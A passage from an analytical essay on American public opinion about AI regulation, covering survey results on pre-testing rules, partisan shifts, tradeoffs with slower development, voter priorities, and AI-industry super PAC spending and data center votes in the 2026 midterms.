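| For: many AI programs are biased against some groups | 77% | 33% |
| Against: officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% | 25% |
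| Against: industry can address risks faster than government | 64% | 22% |
| Against: existing laws already make companies liable | 62% | 20% |
| Against: government should wait for clear evidence, since rules raise prices and slow innovation | 60% | 20% |
| Against: companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% | 19% |

People agreed with much of the case against pre-testing but did not feel strongly about it. On average, about twice as many found an argument for the rule very convincing as found an argument against it very convincing. At least

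69 + 79 − 100 = 48%

were persuaded to some degree that officials would bias the tests and favored the rule anyway. The opponents also had the last word, because their argument about bias came just before the final decision.

Some of the support was lukewarm. While 79% supported the proposal, only 70% rated it above "just tolerable" on the program's scale, so at least 9% of respondents supported it but considered it tolerable at best. Support was lowest among independents, at 63%. They had also heard the least about AI and may be the easiest group for a campaign to sway.

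The survey didn't measure people's opinions before they read the arguments, so it can't show how many minds the arguments changed. For a rough comparison, when the AI Policy Institute asked about a bill requiring safety tests, 71% supported it and 13% opposed it, which is about 85% support among people with a view. That is a little higher than the 79% who supported pre-testing after the longer debate. The two rules differ, but the comparison doesn't suggest that support collapses once people have heard the other side.

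Repeating the survey revealed another case of a steady total hiding movement underneath.

| Proposal | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing | 81% | 79% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 81% |
| Government audits of AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data to government on request | 72% | 74% | 67% | 77% | 81% | 76% |

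Overall support changed by no more than two points, but support for all three proposals rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. Trump succeeded Biden between the surveys, so these shifts probably have the same cause as the swing in answers to Pew's question about confidence in the government to regulate AI. Each respondent rated all three proposals, so an unusual sample of Republicans or Democrats could also have shifted all three results. Large majorities of both parties supported the rules under both presidents, which is a better sign of durability than either survey alone.

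The result may not extend to a pause or to frontier models. Pre-testing, as described, covers software that judges loan and job applications. Most of the arguments for it are about harms that have already happened, while supporters of a pause would have to rely more on possible future harms. The program also gave both sides five arguments of similar length, but in a real campaign one side may spend far more and party leaders may make the arguments.

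A campaign also lasts for months, and people forget what they read. Researchers seem to have measured the effects of AI messages only shortly after people saw them, so nobody knows how quickly those effects fade. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement raised support for political intervention by 6.7 points. If that effect halved each week, less than one point would remain after three weeks. Opponents' messages would fade too, so fast decay might leave opinion about where it started, with an advantage for whoever speaks last before a vote. Researchers could measure the decay by contacting the same participants again after a week and a month.

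### When a restriction costs something

In several polls, large majorities would accept slower AI development in return for safety. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 survey, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, while 9% preferred speed. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach even when the reason for speed was staying ahead of countries like China.

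However, many Americans would see slower development as a benefit rather than a sacrifice, since nearly two-thirds think AI is developing too fast. Pollsters could test support harder by asking whether people would still back the measures if it meant giving up something they want, such as cheaper services, a raise or a treatment for an illness in the family.

No poll discussed here includes a question about giving up anything so concrete in return for a pause or a license. The closest is one of the opposing arguments in the Maryland survey, that companies would pass their costs on to consumers and people could miss out on many of AI's benefits. Although 60% found this convincing, 79% favored pre-testing. But people can easily accept such a tradeoff when they don't know how much prices would rise or which benefits they would lose.

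The specific harm most likely to reduce support for a pause is probably a delay in medical progress. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in health care and 43% expected more good, compared with 64% and 27% in education. Opponents of a pause would therefore do better to talk about delayed cures than about economic growth.

People may also have more to lose from restrictions as AI use grows. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. A pause would leave their existing tools in place, but they would clearly lose something if a regulator withdrew a product. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 didn't visibly reduce support for regulation, but it was a weak test of how people react to such a loss, because the two models were unavailable for less than three weeks and users could switch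 to another company's.

An experiment could measure how much people would sacrifice for a pause. All participants would read about the same pause, but the sacrifice it required would be chosen at random, such as a two-year delay in a cancer drug, $20 a month in higher bills, or none at all. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that the public would accept sacrifices for AI safety rests mostly on survey questions that don't mention any.

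### How highly voters rank AI

People can sincerely support a restriction without letting it affect how they vote. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI highly, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Believing that AI will probably end humanity apparently made voters hardly more likely to treat it as a priority.

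The title's "don't care" is a harsh reading. The question, at least as Jain describes it, has no time limit, so some people may have been thinking of the distant future. Others may worry about AI but doubt that any politician would do much about it. A few may have called extinction likely without believing it, in which case the problem is more that polls overstate the fear than that voters ignore it.

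Voters still had other priorities in November, after the surge of attention. In the Associated Press' survey of voters, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration and health care.

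An issue can still affect policy when voters give it low priority. Legislators risk little by supporting a popular rule that nobody feels strongly about, but they can also quietly drop it with little risk when an industry objects. Companies pay attention to AI rules every day and most voters don't, which gives companies an advantage that polls don't measure.

### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

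The AI industry's allies tested that advantage in the November 2026 elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network supported candidates from both parties.

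In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These results seem to reflect party rather than AI, so they should not be read as a vote for AI regulation. Democrats won at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) cites a projection of at least 258 House seats, the party's most since 1993. In a year like that, Republicans in close races were likely to lose whoever paid for their ads. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including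 those backed by the network that wants stricter rules.

The larger totals in the press are even less informative, because they include cryptocurrency companies. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine losses in the first 12 competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributed about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million to cryptocurrency groups.

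White also explains why a high win rate would have meant little. The main cryptocurrency network boasted of winning 86 of 93 races, but it did so by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. It won 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general election money into safe seats.

AI super PACs put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge describes the super PACs changing tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. If they stayed out of close races because they expected AI money to hurt their candidates, public opinion had an effect before anyone voted. They may also have thought that money goes further in a primary, where fewer people vote.

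A primary is a better test of opinion on AI because voters can't choose by party. The most expensive primary was the Democratic one for New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second, and the industry's money may have helped defeat him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could reject Bores without rejecting his position.

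The ballot measures on data centers gave voters a more direct choice. Stan reports that voters rejected the centers in 40 of 41 measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed building a data center in their community. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win.

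These votes are the strongest evidence that Americans will act to restrict the AI industry, even at some economic cost to themselves. A town that turns away a data center may give up jobs and tax revenue, the benefits that supporters of local data centers most often cited in Quinnipiac's March survey. But opposition was probably already strong in the places that held these votes, and a town that rejects a data center also avoids any strain on its power and water supplies. A pause on frontier models would offer voters no such local benefit, and none of the contests described here was about one.
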